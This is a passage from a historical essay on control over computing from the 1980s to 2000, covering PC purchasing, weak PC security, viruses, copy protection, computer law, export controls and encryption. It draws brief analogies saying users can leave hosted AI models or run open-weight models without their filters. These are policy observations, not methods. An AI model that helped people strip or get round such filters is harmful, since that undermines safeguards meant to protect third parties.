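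The US Air Force provides a more detailed case. When Thomas Conrad became responsible for its information systems in Washington, he found many kinds of microcomputer, some of them home computers, in use in areas critical to national defence. His *Regaining Control Through Centralized Action* lists where the money had come from. Some units had used capital funds, which pay for major equipment, others had used operating funds, which cover day-to-day costs, and some had used slush funds. Some people had bought computers with their own money and used them for official work. They took these computers with them when they moved to another post, so the Air Force could lose both the machine and whatever was on it.

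Users who bought a computer with their own money needed no budget approval. More often, the user's department paid. In a 1983 survey of data-processing managers, 43% of those at sites where other departments had personal computers said those departments always paid out of their own budgets, and another 24% said they usually did.

Purchases too small to review could add up to large sums. Laudon reports that one of the world's largest brokerage firms had more than 20,000 machines on order, at about $5,000 each, or $100 million in all. He estimated that maintenance, training and running time could cost another $5,000 to $20,000 a year for each machine. Head offices therefore had a financial reason to take an interest in the machines, even if they did not care how people used them.

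### What the data-processing managers knew

The research firm Data Decisions ran the 1983 survey, sending questions to data-processing managers at 2,000 organisations. Slightly more than half replied. The sites had over 1,900 employees on average, and each had computer equipment with a rental value of more than $50,000 a month. Laudon (1985) called the survey the largest single study of computing by users themselves, but mistakenly reported that all 2,000 organisations had replied. The trade magazine Datamation (1983) published the survey that November, and Data Decisions' *Micros At Big Firms* gives a fuller account.

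Seventy per cent of the managers thought they should take part in the decision when another department bought a personal computer, and another 20% wanted to choose the model themselves. In practice, at sites where other departments had the machines, only 48% of managers took part in the decision and 18% dictated it.

In the survey's best-known result, only 25% of the managers believed they knew where all the personal computers in their organisation were. That is a share of everyone who replied, including the 13% who were sure they had no such machines. Among the 82% who reported having some, about three in ten believed they knew where all of them were, and another four in ten could account for most. Even so, at a mainframe centre, not knowing where the computers were would have been absurd. Of all who replied, 3% knew that there were personal computers on the site but had no idea where they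 were or what people did with them.

The managers also reported what departments other than their own were doing with the machines, and what they expected within a year.

| Use outside the data-processing department | Now | Expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| New work unsuited to the mainframe | 73% | 82% |
| Word processing | 55% | 71% |
| New work that would have gone on the mainframe | 51% | 63% |
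| Graphics | 36% | 65% |
| Existing work moved off the mainframe | 30% | 69% |
| Replacing time-sharing bought from outside firms | 21% | 33% |

These figures help show how much the personal computer widened access and how much it let users escape the centre's rules. Much of the new computing was work that the mainframe would not have done, so the centre lost no control over it. But about half of the managers also saw new work that would otherwise have gone to the mainframe, where the centre could have recorded who ran it. The managers expected the biggest increase to be in existing work moving off the mainframe.

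The managers' most common worry was data security, which 40% of them mentioned. Another 19% feared inconsistent figures. One manager warned that personal computers could cause mass confusion among managers, because "no one knows where the numbers came from." Sisson heard a similar concern from a Bank of America official, who wondered how the bank's loan officers were deciding on loans with their IBM machines and VisiCalc. The bank could have asked for the program if the work had been done on a mainframe, but the formulas were in files on the loan officers' own disks, and there might be as many versions as there were officers.

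### Who decided, according to the people using them

Laudon wanted to know what offices really did with personal computers, because many organisations had official policies that nobody followed. He chose 25 organisations known as large users of the machines, including 11 of the biggest banks in the New York area, two insurers and two brokerage firms. Within each, he picked an office that used personal computers heavily. Researchers interviewed users and managers there, then filled in a questionnaire.

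The researchers asked who mattered most in a range of decisions, from buying hardware to checking data. Individual users ranked first, followed by the personal-computer coordinators some offices had appointed, then division managers, then the data-processing department, just above "no one". The department's influence was greatest in repairs and network connections, but it did not make even those decisions alone.

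This seems to contradict the Data Decisions survey, in which 47% of data-processing managers said their own department had a great deal of influence over purchases and only 26% said the same of individual users. Each group probably overrated its own influence. Laudon's interviews are better evidence of what happened day to day in offices, since the people he asked were there. But he deliberately chose leading users in one industry and mostly one city, and he called his figures exploratory. A manufacturer with a dozen personal computers in its accounts department might have controlled them much more closely.

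He found that more than half of the organisations trained their users, suggested or developed applications, and kept libraries of programs or data. The practices that might have caught mistakes were the least common: checking the quality of data, checking programs and formulas, and reviewing documentation. Yet the same organisations named security and accuracy as their most serious problems.

### Bans, committees and approved lists

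Few data-processing managers wanted to keep personal computers out. In the Data Decisions survey, 59% favoured their use by other departments, 34% were somewhat favourable, and only 6% were opposed to any degree. Most managers expected the machines to make their own jobs harder at first and easier later. Most organisations had to work out how to regain some control without conflict. Much of the evidence on what they tried comes from the National Research Council volume, in which contributors often described their own policies and had reason to present them as successes.

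Conrad tried a ban at the Air Force, approving no purchases of microcomputers for almost a year. He wrote that this caught everyone's attention and made people cooperate on a common set of requirements. He does not report how many machines people acquired anyway, and the ban did not cover computers that officers already owned. It was also meant to be temporary. In October 1983 the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps signed a joint contract with one supplier, Zenith Data Systems, and the Air Force had to buy all its microcomputers through that contract for the following year. The price was about 55% below retail, and this discount may have done more than the requirement to keep units buying the standard machine.

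The rest of the federal government considered a ban and decided against it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Small Computers in the Federal Government* (1983) that small computers had spread much faster than agencies' efforts to manage them. Existing guidance dealt with large machines in central sites. In *Managed Innovation*, Kline describes the response of the General Services Administration, which he led and which handles much of the government's purchasing. Federal employees were already bringing in their own equipment and using it for work. A study group considered a moratorium on purchases but chose to let the activity continue while agencies learned from it.

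The group also asked an advisory board, made up mainly of company vice-presidents, what controls their firms had. About half reported tight controls and the rest reported rather loose ones. Some of those with loose controls wished they could start again with more control.

Kline's agency then ran a small trial of approval by committee. It invited its 30,000 employees to propose uses for personal computers, each with a justification of at most one page and an estimate of the productivity gain. Two reviewers, one who understood the technology and one who knew the agency's work, read more than 100 proposals and approved about half. Department heads at Virginia Polytechnic had judged work in much the same way, once and in advance. The agency reported that the people it approved worked faster and better. But an employee whose proposal was rejected could still bring a computer from home, and Kline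 does not say whether any did. Elsewhere, Data Decisions found few committees that reviewed what departments planned to do with their computers.

Lists of recommended models were far more common, and almost three-quarters of the managers in that survey issued one. Most lists were only advice, because few managers could dictate a purchase. They served mainly to make repairs and training manageable and to let machines exchange data. Omand opposed even that much standardisation because he thought the technology was changing too fast for a central office to choose well. He advised companies to let users pick products that met their current needs. He wanted companies to focus on their data instead, and said a "red flag" should go up when one person began keeping a whole department's records on a personal computer, because other people might not be able to find or repair them.

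In *Managing Personal Computer Use*, a field study of eight firms, Pyburn (1986) warned that overly tight control might drive users "underground", where formal standards had little effect. A data-processing manager who banned a machine could therefore fail to learn that employees were using it.

### Information centres, and what kept users coming back

Many companies tried to steer users by helping them. They set up information centres where employees could try equipment, take classes and get advice. The insurance group CIGNA provides the fullest case. In *Control Through Persuasion*, Loren, CIGNA's senior vice-president for systems, traces the approach to a support group that began in 1975, well before the company had personal computers.

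The first problem for CIGNA's support group was that employees were buying time-sharing from outside firms. The group encouraged the practice, steered employees towards certain suppliers and monitored what they used the service for. CIGNA then built its own time-sharing system, which cost users less and gave them easier access to company data. Most of the outside work moved to that system, except where employees needed a database that only an outside firm had.

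When personal computers became popular, CIGNA used its support staff in a similar way. It opened information centres in half a dozen places, and so many people came that the staff could not keep up. The company then made training compulsory for microcomputer users, issued more standards and produced a catalogue of approved products. Loren wrote that users' dependence on this advice had become "technology handcuffs". He considered this an ideal relationship because his staff could steer users where the staff wanted them to go.

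This kind of control worked only on people who wanted something the department offered. It worked well on CIGNA's time-sharing users, who cared about price and data, but it would have done little about someone who wanted to keep a calculation private. Providers of hosted AI models can likewise keep many customers by being cheaper and better than anything those customers could run themselves, but someone who wants to avoid a filter still has a reason to leave, even if the hosted model is cheaper.

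Computer departments had the most control over access to company data. Employees could buy a spreadsheet program without permission, but they still needed the department to get company records such as last month's invoices. Nine in ten of the managers in the Data Decisions survey thought their department should help personal-computer users reach central databases. Among managers at sites where other departments had the machines, only 44% were doing so, though 74% expected to within a year. Sisson wanted to keep users from changing the companies' master files directly, so that all updates still went through the mainframe's checks and logs. Users could copy the data and analyse it as they liked, but the centre could no longer tell what they did with the copies.

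Laudon found more controls where offices had connected their personal computers to the company's network. Managers in those offices were much more likely to check the quality of work on the machines, and coordinators, division managers and data-processing staff all had more say. Longer ownership of the machines did not seem to explain this. He found an average difference of only a few months, and the less experienced organisations did more checking on four of seven management practices. The number of machines did not explain it either, since some offices had many personal computers and almost no policy.

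Networks could plausibly lead to controls, because a department that connects a machine to the host can attach conditions to the connection, as network administrators later did routinely. But Laudon's data cannot show that they did. As he acknowledged, some firms had good networks and a habit of central planning before they owned any personal computers, and that habit could have produced both the connections and the controls. The study covered only 25 organisations, so a few well-run banks could also account for much of the difference.

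Such conditions still did not affect most machines. According to Laudon's summary of the 1983 survey, people outside the data-processing departments used around 80% of their personal computers only as stand-alone machines.

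## 1983 to 1995: what a stand-alone computer could not enforce

A personal computer with no connection to a host could enforce only the rules installed on the machine itself. Most models could run a chosen program at startup, and that program could ask for a password, offer a short menu of permitted tasks and keep a log. CTSS had enforced passwords and quotas in software at MIT twenty years earlier, but it relied on features of the mainframe's processor that most office machines lacked, as Dennis Steinauer explained to managers in the National Bureau of Standards' *Security of Personal Computer Systems* (1985).

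### Three missing mechanisms

According to Steinauer, typical personal computers lacked separate processor states for the operating system and users' programs, privileged instructions that only the operating system could use, and memory protection to keep users' programs away from the operating system's code.

Suppose an office shares one personal computer and keeps its salary file on the hard disk. The supervisor installs a program that intercepts every request to open a file and asks for a password. A word processor that opens files in the normal way will trigger the password prompt. But a different program can send instructions straight to the disk, and the processor will carry them out because it has no means of detecting that they come from a user. The program can also find the password check in memory and overwrite it.

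Some ways around the check needed no programming. A user could restart the machine from a floppy disk that held another copy of the operating system, so that the password program never ran. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guideline on Office Automation Security* (1986) describes this method and warns that ordinary commercial utility programs could also get past security software. Deleting the salary file would not necessarily have protected it either, because the ERASE command usually just marked a file as deleted and left its contents on the disk. Shops sold programs that recovered such files.

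Anyone at the desk could also open the case and change the circuit boards. A computing centre could afford a guarded room because it cost little compared with the mainframe, but few offices would build one for a machine worth a little over $2,000. Steinauer therefore recommended simple physical measures, such as locking the door or the computer and putting floppy disks with sensitive files in a drawer. For very sensitive work, he suggested buying a separate computer and using it for nothing else. Ware's task force had considered much the same thing in 1970, as a retreat from time-sharing. By 1985 computers were so cheap that Steinauer could list having a dedicated machine among the advantages of the personal computer.

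Steinauer argued that personal computers needed these protections because most office machines were too expensive to sit idle, so several people shared them, and because users could not remove a hard disk and put it away at the end of the day. He thought designers had left the protections out because they assumed each machine would have only one user, with nobody else to guard against.

His reply works for a shared office machine, where an employer can appoint someone to set the rules. It does not apply to someone who owns a computer and works on it alone, because even with all three mechanisms, the owner would also have been the administrator and could have changed any rule the machine enforced.

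### No certificate at the lowest passing grade

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, wrote its guideline for federal offices that handled secret or sensitive information. The guideline covered word processors and file servers as well as personal computers. As of December 1986, no such system was certified at even class C1 of the Defense Department's security criteria.

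These criteria ran from D, for systems that failed to qualify for a higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Class C1 was meant for cooperative users whose data were all equally sensitive. Users had to prove their identity, for example with a password, and be able to choose who else could use their files. The system had to protect the passwords and prevent users' programs from tampering with its security code. Testers had to confirm that there was no obvious way around the controls. An audit trail became compulsory only at C2.

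A competent programmer could have written a login screen and a list of permitted users for almost any personal computer. Protecting that code from other programs was harder, because it almost always required a processor with more than one privilege level.

The lack of certificates is weak evidence on its own, since some makers may never have asked for an evaluation. The National Computer Security Center also gave a more convincing technical reason, which was that security packages were easy to get around on every office system of the time whose processor had only one state. Small computers did not have to be built this way. Some microprocessors already had the necessary features, and the center thought that a system based on one could reach class B1 with the right additions. IBM's PC AT of 1984 had such a processor, but DOS, the operating system most buyers ran on it, did not use the protections,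 though later operating systems did.

The center still saw some value in the add-on packages. They could stop an honest user from accidentally opening or deleting a colleague's files, and anyone else would have to make a deliberate effort. A filter that a developer supplies with an open-weight model has similar strengths and weaknesses. It may help a business keep its own chatbot polite, but someone who wants to avoid the filter can run the model without it.

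### What the host could still enforce

A personal computer that connected to a host had no more rights there than a terminal. The host could require the same password, and it still controlled which data it sent and how much. The National Bureau of Standards guide also recommends keeping audit records on the host whenever someone uses it, because users could too easily change or delete records on a personal computer. Steinauer expected little from asking employees to keep a log by hand. When staff prepared transactions on their own machines and sent them to the host, he wanted the host to recheck the entries and keep its own record of them.

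The host controlled only the transfer, not later use of the copy. Personal computers also made large transfers easier, because they could save data straight to disk, often faster than an ordinary terminal could receive it. Many communications programs could store a host's telephone number and the user's password, so anyone who sat down at the machine could log in. Steinauer wanted companies to forbid this, because it made the host's security depend on the security of the office where the personal computer was kept.

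Steinauer thought managers' greatest worry was probably that outsiders would use personal computers to break into hosts. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager's computer dials one number after another until it finds a military machine. That summer the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, had got into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer centre. Steinauer replied that personal computers created "almost no new host system security threats". They could do little to a host that a terminal could not, and companies had long been able to buy protection against misuse of terminals. Some devices hung up on a caller and rang back at a number the company had on file. He wrote that managers could easily defeat even a program that tried thousands of passwords if they used the measures they had, and he blamed them rather than the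 new machines if they did not.

Steinauer was mostly right about the methods of attack. Bassham and Polk (1992), in *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks*, still found that intruders generally used known weaknesses, many of them simple mistakes in how a system was set up. But his argument did not address the number of potential attackers. Few people had kept a terminal at home, whereas millions were buying computers that could dial a host with a modem.

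Many organisations also failed to use the protections available to them. *Management Guide to the Protection of Information Resources* (Helsing, Swanson and Todd, 1989) warned federal managers that many automated systems lacked control points that had existed in manual and batch processing. Managers had often assumed that the computer's operators were taking care of security, but by then the user or manager who wrote a program was often the only person running it.

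### Viruses

A virus is code that attaches copies of itself to other programs and runs when they do. Bassham and Polk found that every virus circulating among the public attacked personal computers. One of the first, Elk Cloner, appeared on the Apple II in 1981. By August 1989 there were 22 known viruses for the Atari ST, 21 for the IBM PC, 18 for the Amiga and 12 for the Macintosh.

Any program on these machines, including a virus, could change another program's file or even the operating system. Bassham and Polk point out that the operating system treated such changes as "legal". Brain, the first virus for the IBM PC, copied itself to the part of a floppy disk that the computer read when it started. Bassham and Polk date it to 1986, but White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, date the first sighting to October 1987. Two brothers who sold software in Lahore wrote Brain and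 put their names and address in the code. They later said they had wanted to catch people copying their programs.

The lack of access controls only partly explains why viruses spread on personal computers and not on larger ones. In the 1980s the researcher Fred Cohen needed only eight hours to write an experimental virus that could penetrate Unix, a multi-user operating system. Bassham and Polk suggest that the huge number of people with the same kind of personal computer and the way they shared software also mattered. Personal computer users constantly swapped disks of ready-to-run programs, while administrators of shared systems more often exchanged source code, which a virus of this type does not infect.

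Protected, shared systems could also suffer large outbreaks, but these usually ended within hours or days, while viruses on personal computers continued to circulate for years. On 2 November 1988 a worm, which copies itself between computers over a network without attaching itself to a program, spread through Unix machines on the internet. It exploited software flaws and poor administration, and slowed many of the machines until they were almost useless.

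White and colleagues at IBM measured how common the viruses were by collecting reports for six years from organisations with several hundred thousand personal computers in all. By 1995 thousands of viruses for DOS existed, but fewer than 10% of them had appeared in a real incident in this group, and ten viruses caused two-thirds of the incidents in the latest year. A well-prepared organisation could expect about one incident per 1,000 machines every three months. These organisations were mostly large and American, and all had a central office that dealt with infections, so the rate may have been higher in small firms and homes.

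In early 1992 news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe the disks of hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. White and colleagues estimated that it would destroy data on about as many computers as would lose a disk to ordinary hardware failure that day. So many people bought anti-virus software and checked their computers that reports of every kind of virus rose sharply. The most common virus, Stoned, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo.

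Anti-virus software and a central office for incidents greatly reduced how many of an organisation's machines each outbreak infected. The office recorded the virus, the date and place of each infection, and the number of machines infected. Companies recovered a little of the oversight they had lost, though it covered infections rather than employees' work.

Worldwide, however, White and colleagues concluded that anti-virus software had not caused the main changes in which viruses were common. This finding is more credible because their employer sold such software. Brain declined because people began starting their computers from hard disks, which it did not infect. Another virus, Jerusalem, often prevented Microsoft Windows from starting, so Windows users had to remove it before they could work. People had begun starting from hard disks and using Windows for reasons other than fighting viruses.

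### Copy protection

Software publishers wanted customers to use only the copies they had paid for, and tried to enforce this rule on machines the publishers did not own. Many recorded their disks in an unusual way so that the computer's normal copying command would fail. This is the closest parallel from the period to a safeguard in released weights, because in both cases the developer wants a restriction to work on a copy that somebody else controls.

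Tools for defeating the protection soon appeared. In 1981 an unknown company, Omega Software Systems, advertised Locksmith, a program for copying protected Apple II disks. According to Vice's *Don't Copy That Floppy*, angry publishers threatened to stop advertising in a magazine that had run the ad. A columnist in Compute! (1986) wrote that anyone who took the trouble could break almost any scheme within half an hour. This is one writer's estimate, but it is plausible because a protected program had to check its own disk, and the design of the machines let a user alter the program to skip the check.

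Meanwhile, honest customers had trouble making backups or moving a program to a new computer. If a customer's machine broke, the program might not run on the replacement, as Steinauer had also warned.

Ashton-Tate (1986), which made the database program dBASE, said in January of that year that illegal copying abroad was costing American software companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishers had a reason to give high estimates, and many people who copied a program would never have bought it. Ashton-Tate still dropped copy protection in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Ashton-Tate Ends Copy Protection* reported that the company was the last major developer to at least partly drop its codes, and that the codes had mostly failed to deter piracy. A week earlier, Lotus had agreed to let about 400 of its biggest customers remove its codes.

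Ashton-Tate also began charging for telephone support, at $60 for six months for an individual and $4,000 a year for a company. Ashton-Tate could not prevent someone from copying a disk, but it could refuse to answer that person's questions. CIGNA's computer staff had relied on a similar advantage when they made their advice too useful for employees to ignore.

Autodesk tried a stronger method with its drafting program, AutoCAD. It supplied a small device that plugged into the computer, and the program would not run unless the device responded correctly to a signal. The company first used this lock abroad, where it caused little trouble, and then extended it to the United States. Walker (1986), in *Why We're Removing the Hardware Lock*, told Autodesk's employees that the company was withdrawing it there after customers reacted angrily. Other firms were selling products that they claimed would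 defeat the lock, and the best known was itself copy-protected.

Walker's main reason for dropping the lock was commercial. Sales had been excellent, but they always rose after a new release, and he could not show that the lock had added much. He admitted that some users with illegal copies might be waiting to see whether Autodesk gave in before paying $2,750 for each legal copy. He was also angry with computer makers for selling machines that did nothing to protect software, and wanted them to put a chip with a serial number in every new model. Autodesk kept the lock on its foreign versions, so this kind of control could last where customers accepted it.

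Publishers could tolerate weak copy protection because they needed only enough paying customers, and a thousand illegal copies did not ruin a company with a hundred thousand legal ones. A safeguard against dangerous uses of an AI model may have to meet a much higher standard, because stopping most people would not be enough if a single user could do great harm.

### What the law reached

Legislators outlawed some of the acts that the machines did not prevent. Virginia had made computer time a kind of property in 1978, after a court overturned Lund's conviction, and many other states passed laws on computer crime. In October 1984 Congress made it a federal crime to obtain national defence secrets, or people's bank and credit records, from a computer without authority. The law also banned tampering with computers that the federal government used. A House committee mentioned *WarGames* in its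 report on the bill.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offences covering fraud, damage and trade in stolen passwords. Much of it applied only to a "federal interest computer", meaning one used by a bank or the federal government, or one of several computers in different states used to commit the crime. The fraud offence also did not apply if the person obtained only computer time, so it would probably not have covered Lund.

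Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, became the best-known defendant under the 1986 act for releasing the internet worm. A jury convicted him in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to get into the computers without authority.

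That emphasis on unauthorised access made the law poorly suited to prosecuting someone who wrote a virus that then spread on other people's floppy disks. In 1994 Congress added offences for knowingly transmitting harmful code. Britain had criminalised unauthorised changes to a computer's contents in 1990, and in 1995 a court there sentenced Christopher Pile to 18 months in prison for spreading viruses he had written.

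Copyright law covered unlicensed copying but gave publishers little help against tools that defeated copy protection. Since 1980 it had allowed the owner of a program to make a backup. Vault, a company that sold copy-protected disks to publishers, sued Quaid Software over a program that defeated its protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Quaid, partly because customers could use the program to make lawful backups. Congress did not pass a general ban on such tools until 1998. In the meantime, the publishers' trade association concentrated on businesses and other organisations, where it could demand an audit and where an unhappy employee might report illegal copies.

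| Act | Position under US federal law in 1995 |
|---|---|
| Taking customers' records from a bank's computer without authority | A crime since 1984 |
| Knowingly sending harmful code to other people's computers | A specific offence since 1994 |
| Selling illegal copies of software | A crime, and since 1992 a felony for ten or more copies worth over $2,500 within 180 days |
| Giving a friend a copy of a program for nothing | The publisher could sue, but it was not usually a crime |
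| Making a backup of a program one owned | Legal since 1980 |
| Writing a virus and keeping it on one's own disk | No offence |
| Analysing one's own data on one's own computer | No offence |

These laws applied mainly when someone harmed another person's computer, data or business. None required people to register a computer or keep a record of what they did with it. Copying software for a friend was unlawful, but publishers could rarely find out about it.

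In 1994 prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, an MIT student, with running an electronic bulletin board where people could exchange commercial software free of charge. They put the publishers' losses at more than $1 million. Because LaMacchia had made no money from it, he had not committed criminal copyright infringement, so the prosecutors used the law against wire fraud instead. The judge dismissed the case that December. He criticised LaMacchia's behaviour but warned that, under the government's argument, the many home users who copied a single program for themselves would also be criminals. Congress changed the law in 1997 so that prosecutors could charge people for large-scale copying even if they made no profit.

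## 1980s to 2000: export controls on computers and encryption

Computer-crime laws punished people for what they did with a computer, while export controls limited who could get one in the first place. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that CoCom's members met regularly in Paris, agreed on a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales.

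Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made that rule unworkable, because factories around the world were making millions of them and dealers sold them without asking who would use them. In January 1985 the department dropped the requirement for a first group of personal computers, including the IBM PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, describes the change as an admission that officials could no longer control such machines, however useful they were to an enemy.

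### A threshold based on speed

Officials still wanted to control the most powerful computers, so they needed a way to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated their sales of about ten named supercomputers. New models were also covered if they could do more than 100 million calculations a second. The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula for rating any computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

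The rating depended only on the hardware, and rose with the number of operations a processor could do each second and the length of the numbers it handled. A 64-bit operation had full weight, and a 32-bit operation had two-thirds. Each extra processor that shared the same memory added three-quarters of its own rating. Intel's Pentium III rated about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, so a workstation with two of them rated 1,300 + 0.75 × 1,300, or about 2,275.

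In 1991 the United States and Japan set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Companies needed a licence to sell machines above that threshold to most countries. For riskier destinations, the buyer also had to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited the machine's use, and limits on who could go near it. These buyers had to run something like a closed shop on a foreign government's behalf. India's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it.

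The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. CoCom ended that year, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members reported sales to one another but could not veto them.

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while those in South America and South Korea needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Iran, North Korea and five other countries could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the Federal Register (2000) and McLoughlin and Fergusson list the thresholds for that tier.

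| In force from | Licence threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Licence threshold for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The final figure was more than 140 times the 1991 threshold. In January 2002 the government announced that it would raise the threshold again, to 190,000 MTOPS, which was high enough to exempt a popular 32-processor server from the controls.

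### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* Congress had recently required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence application. If they did not object, a civilian buyer in China could buy the G4 without a licence, but a military buyer there always needed one. A buyer in France or Canada could order it without going through this process.

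Apple used the rule in an advertisement that claimed the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time. The rule actually covered civilian goods that might also have military uses. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats another exaggeration by calling the rule a ban. Sales to third-tier customers required a notice or a licence but were not banned.

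The White House had announced in July, before the G4 went on sale, that it would raise the threshold from 2,000 to 6,500. But the law gave Congress six months to review the change, so the old threshold applied until early 2000. Other consumer products were also about to exceed it. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Daley showed reporters a PlayStation due out that Christmas and said the old rules would have controlled its export.

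### Which computers a government can keep track of

Goodman, a professor of information systems, had chaired a panel that proposed a test for when to stop controlling a computer. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) lists eight characteristics of a commodity:

- Factories had made at least a million units.
- It cost less than $25,000.
- At least two countries outside CoCom produced it.
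- Buyers could get it through several kinds of seller.
- Another product could do the same work.
- It took up less than a cubic metre.
- Buyers needed no special qualifications.
- It needed no servicing, or firms other than the maker could service it.

The panel thought governments should not control a computer that met any six of these conditions. A personal computer with Intel's 80286 chip easily met six, while a supercomputer met few, if any.

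In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree, though the most and least controllable machines were easy to tell apart. They considered a machine's size, age, price, sales channels and ease of upgrading, and how many customers had one. They also looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves.

| Factor | Supercomputer | Personal computer |
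|---|---|---|
| Size | Large and heavy, often with special cooling and power | Fits on a desk |
| Price | Often millions of dollars | As little as about $1,000 by 1991 |
| Number in use | Tens or hundreds of a model | Millions |
| Sales channels | The maker sells and installs it | Dealers and shops sell it to anyone |
| Service and upgrades | The maker's staff visit for years | The owner or a local shop can do the work |
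| Foreign supply | Few makers, mostly American and Japanese | Makers in many countries |

Servers with several processors were the difficult cases. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge machines, many through other firms. A customer could buy a small version below the licensing threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, switch it off, add processor boards and restart it as a machine that would have needed a licence. The company was confident that it knew where nearly all the machines were, but it could not know how many processors each one now had.

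Goodman and colleagues used machines like these to estimate that the limit of control was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about three times the threshold then in force. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, when many were in use and second-hand ones were coming onto the market. On that basis, they expected the limit to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

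They also asked engineers and military users for the least powerful computer that could do their work. One group of weapons-research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including defending ships against missiles, needed at least about 10,000. So in 1995, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 could have been both enforceable and useful. By 1997, the lowest enforceable threshold would probably have passed 7,000.

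In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO) criticised the Stanford team for lacking evidence that the machines were available worldwide or that the government had too few resources to control them. In a later report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO pointed out that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

These criticisms cast doubt on the exact figures. Goodman and colleagues had only about three months, relied partly on manufacturers' data, and admitted that people would disagree about how much effort a control was worth. The general trend is harder to dispute, because the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, later confirmed their prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications,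 and Export Control Policy* that hardware controls were still workable but much weaker than before.

### PGP and the 40-bit limit

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States put strong encryption on its list of munitions, and until the end of 1996 companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The government was mainly concerned that foreign targets could use it to defeat American eavesdropping and that criminals could use it against police wiretaps.

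Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. It let people with ordinary personal computers encrypt their email so well that no known method could decode the messages in a practical amount of time. Zimmermann gave it away, partly because he feared that Congress would soon press companies to leave the government a way to read encrypted messages. Other people posted it on the internet, and within days users outside the United States had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

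By then the rules had become hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing printed encryption programs, but ruled that a floppy disk with the same programs needed a licence. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program, without anyone exporting a file.

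From 1992 the US government gave quick export approval to mass-market software that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one message from the export version by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

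### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Companies would build the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves. During each call, the chip would send a short block of data that identified the chip and let police work out the key for that call.

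Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block's authenticity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the block would be useless to the police.

Use of Clipper was voluntary outside the government, which was a bigger problem for the chip than the flaw Blaze had found. Anyone who did not want officials to hold a key could use PGP, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. Few people bought the devices, and the administration had largely abandoned the chip by 1996.

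### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he would need a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that source code was speech and that the government could not require permission to publish it.

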